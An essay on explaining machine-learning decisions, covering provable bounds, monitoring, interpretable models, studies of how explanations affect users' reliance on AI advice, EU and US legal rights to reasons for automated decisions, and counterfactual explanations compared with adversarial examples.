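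Suppose a tiny controller receives two readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It calculates

u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a − b),

and raises the water temperature by u − v degrees. Since u must be between 0 and 2, and v between 0 and 1, the change must be between −1 and 2 degrees. The engineer has now proved that the controller never raises the temperature by more than 2 degrees, without trying a single pair of readings.

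The lower bound is too cautious, since the temperature change is never negative. The value of v can be large only when a is large, and then u is at least as large. The calculation leaves out this connection, so it can't prove that the controller never cools the water. Failing to prove that a system is safe is therefore not evidence that it is unsafe.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that most real situations can't be specified precisely enough for a proof. Even if there were a proof, it wouldn't help the engineer learn to run the plant. She would know that the controller changes the setting by at most 2 degrees, but not why it changed it by 1.4 on a damp afternoon.

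Fixed limits are simpler because nobody has to analyse the network. A separate program blocks any setting beyond a threshold, as the local control system did in Google's data centres. But limits only rule out the worst outcomes. A controller could stay within them and waste a tenth of the plant's electricity without setting off an alarm. Limits are also little help to someone who wants to contest a decision. A bank can cap the size of its loans, but a rejected applicant can't use the cap to find out whether the bank made a mistake.

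### Noticing that conditions have changed

Monitoring continues a trial's measurements after people start to use the system. It is the most direct way to check whether old results still hold, but it can be slow. Suppose a diagnostic system's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. In 1,000 cases, a hospital would expect about 40 errors instead of 20. Chance typically moves a count of 20 by only four or five, so the hospital would notice. In 100 cases, the expected count would rise only from two to four, which could easily be due to chance. The hospital also has to learn which results were wrong, which can take years for a prediction of survival after colon cancer.

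Some decisions also make it impossible to check whether they were wrong. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) distinguishes between prediction and prescription. People can compare a predicted house price with the actual sale price. But when a bank uses a network to refuse a loan, the decision determines what happens next, so there is no independent fact to compare it with, and the bank will never find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

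Monitoring can show that something is wrong without showing what. If the cooling plant's power use rises, the cause might be a faulty sensor or a new tenant with a room full of computers, and the engineer can't fix the problem until she knows which. Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could help, because doctors who see the reasons for individual predictions may notice a strange one and report it, which could expose a fault in the whole system before many errors build up.

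### Using a simpler model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A short table of points, like the decision tree for the power grid, needs no separate explanation because people can read how it reaches a decision. Cinà and colleagues cite one such model that predicted strokes as accurately as the best machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already used.

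Being able to read a model can also prevent dangerous mistakes. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. If doctors had relied on the predictions to assign intensive care, they might have withheld it from patients who needed it. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

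The network was right about what happened to asthma patients under normal care, but it would have been a mistake to use its predictions for a different decision. A trial of that decision might also have revealed the problem, but only after patients had come to harm.

Babic and colleagues object that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one may be very hard to find, and sometimes may not exist. This is especially likely for text and images. The lack of such a model is also the main difficulty with superhuman systems, because a short table of familiar measurements leaves out any pattern people have not noticed.

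The best way to choose between a simple model and one that people can't read is to build both for the case at hand. If the simple one does as well, there is little reason to use the other. If it does worse, people have to decide whether being able to read it is worth the loss in performance. Using 1% more electricity might be acceptable for a controller that operators understand, but missing several cancers a year probably would not be. Reading a simple model also shows only how that model works, so people can't learn from it what the stronger system has discovered.

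### Which decisions need reasons?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks it is a mistake to demand that AI in general be explicable. In his view, the need for an explanation depends on whether an action could do harm, not on who or what performed it. He asks his daughter why she hit her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started to dance. He would therefore allow opaque systems to make low-risk decisions, such as locking a credit card until the customer confirms a suspicious payment.

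Robbins thinks explainable machine learning is redundant for decisions that do need reasons. To judge whether a bank refused a loan for an acceptable reason, someone must already know which considerations are acceptable. He argues that programmers could then write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

This argument overlooks that people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones in advance. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could tell when a situation broke a rule, but struggled to write the rules down. A programmer who knows which considerations are relevant may also not know how to combine them. A bank may be sure that income and debt both matter without knowing how much debt is too much at each level of income. Robbins accepts that an explanation might reveal a useful consideration nobody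 had thought of, and says that people could then program it by hand, but they could do this only if they were able to describe it.

One of Robbins's examples is a network that recognises cancerous moles better than dermatologists do. He thinks it needn't give reasons, because the only consequence of calling a mole malignant is a biopsy. But if the network calls a cancer harmless, the patient could die. Robbins also mentions that the network did worse on dark skin, which he regards as a problem with its performance rather than with the lack of an explanation. He is right that testing each group separately would reveal this, but a patient whom the network wrongly reassured may still want to know what went wrong in her case.

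Babic and colleagues are sympathetic to Robbins's view, and argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. They imagine a transparent method of allocating donated organs that is fair except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's chances by a tenth. They are right that understanding this method would make people trust it less, but the example is also a good argument for explanations. A trial that measured survival would be unlikely to reveal the rule about sports cars, and patients could hardly object to a rule they didn't know about.

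### How explanations affect the people who read them

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current explanation methods give doctors false reassurance about individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study how a system behaves in general. They worry that a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single result makes sense, as with the heatmaps of the retina.

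Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study of chest X-rays in which heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at showing where disease was. Cinà and colleagues reply that the difficulty is greatest with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. But if an explanation cites a patient's blood glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons.

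Explanations can also make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also received explanations in ordinary language. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. The two groups overrode wrong advice at similar rates (40.0% and 37.7%).

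Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the advice. This was a mistake, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not affect people's decisions.

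Persuading people to follow advice still helps if the advice is usually right, and explanations did improve the accuracy of decisions in this experiment. Consider a task with two possible answers, in which a share q of the advice is correct. If an explanation makes people follow all advice d percentage points more often, their accuracy changes by

qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d.

When q is 0.75 and d is 4, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. If conditions change and only 40% of the advice is correct, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. An explanation that only persuades therefore does harm when the system begins to fail, which is when people most need to notice its errors.

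Doctors are vulnerable to bad advice too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice accompanied by explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. *AI Consilium* attributes the harm in this experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, to the biased advice, and says that visual explanations failed to remove it. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

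Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. Other research they cite suggests that people's ability to check a claim for themselves matters more. A pathologist can look for tumour cells next to fat, and an engineer can compare two temperature sensors, but neither can check a claim that the network gave most weight to a certain region. Designers can also reduce overreliance by making advice harder to accept, although this requires more effort from users.

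Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations produced after a decision can be useful even if they only approximate the system's reasoning. They say these explanations can give doctors a working understanding of the system, improve the combined accuracy of doctor and system, and help doctors justify their decisions. The improvement in Mishra and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, but it does little to help someone who needs to know when *not* to trust the advice.

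### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that this requires an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. The customer in that case had been refused a €10 mobile phone contract. A company that wants to withhold some of this information from the customer as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

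Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations on high-risk systems, which may affect how soon people can use this right in practice.

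In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the specific, principal reasons a lender refused them credit. The lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

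Outside credit, American law often doesn't depend on an explanation of how a decision was made. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of strict liability, under which someone injured by a badly designed product can win compensation without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose the design. Juries don't have to explain their conclusions. In some discrimination cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group are enough to require the decision-maker to justify it.

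Strict liability could compensate people harmed by a system that nobody can explain. It would also give the owner a reason to test the system well. But a loan applicant who received compensation still wouldn't know what to change before applying again.

An organisation could also prepare for questions that nobody has asked yet. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that designers store the data behind each decision, so that investigators can rerun it with one fact altered. A new question may still be unanswerable if nobody recorded the relevant fact. A company that never recorded its customers' ages, for example, can't easily find out which of its other data substitute for age. Courts already have ways to deal with missing evidence, such as drawing conclusions against the party that could have provided it.

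### "Had your income been higher"

A counterfactual explanation seems well suited to these legal duties. Browne and Swift discuss an example by Wachter and colleagues where a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. This explanation is short, shows her a way to get a different result, and doesn't reveal the bank's model.

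To find such an explanation, a program looks for an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to the real input x but leads to a different decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

Here f is the network, y′ is the decision the applicant wanted, and d measures how far apart the two inputs are.

Browne and Swift point out that researchers use the same calculation to make adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In Kohli's example, a network recognises a school bus but calls it an ostrich after someone makes small changes to the picture. "Had these pixels been slightly different, the answer would have been *ostrich*" is a true counterfactual but doesn't help anyone understand why the network recognised a bus.

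Wachter and colleagues thought adversarial examples differ from good explanations partly because of how researchers measure distance. Adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many inputs at once, while a good explanation would change only a few. But Browne and Swift cite experiments in which changing a single pixel fooled a network, and the result was no easier to understand. Wachter and colleagues also suggested that adversarial pictures don't represent possible situations. Browne and Swift reply that some of these pictures still fool networks after someone has printed and photographed them.

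They answer that a counterfactual explains a decision only if the features it changes mean something to the person who receives it, as income does to a loan applicant and the redness of one pixel does not. In principle, the explanation could refer to features inside the network instead. They imagine telling a user that a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. This works because people know what hubcaps are. It would not work for a unit that researchers have found responds to cats, foxes and cars, or for a pattern that nobody can describe.

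Even a counterfactual about a familiar feature can be misleading if the network also uses an unnamed pattern. Suppose a bank's network gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income, then adds or subtracts up to 20 points for a pattern in the timing of their card payments. The bank lends to anyone with at least 40 points. Most people who earn £30,000 get 12 points for the pattern, so they have 42 in total and receive loans. One applicant with the same income loses 5 points for the pattern, so she has only 25 and the bank refuses her.

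With an income of £45,000 she would have had exactly 40 points, so the counterfactual about income is true. It may be useful if she is about to get a better job. But most people with her present income get loans, so the pattern in her payments, not her income, explains why the bank treated her differently from them.

An answer that mentioned only her income would probably not satisfy EU law, because the Court of Justice held that customers must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The payment pattern would surely also count as one of the main elements of the decision under Article 86.

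The American rule may be easier to satisfy. If the payments were a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to mention them. But the lender needn't explain how they counted against her, so "timing of card payments" might be enough. She would then know which records mattered but not what was wrong with them, and couldn't predict the lender's next decision.

The bank could search for changes to her payments that would have led to a loan. If paying one bill a week earlier would have been enough, she could act on that even though nobody can name the pattern. But if the smallest successful change involved shifting two hundred payments by a few hours each, the answer would be of little use to her.
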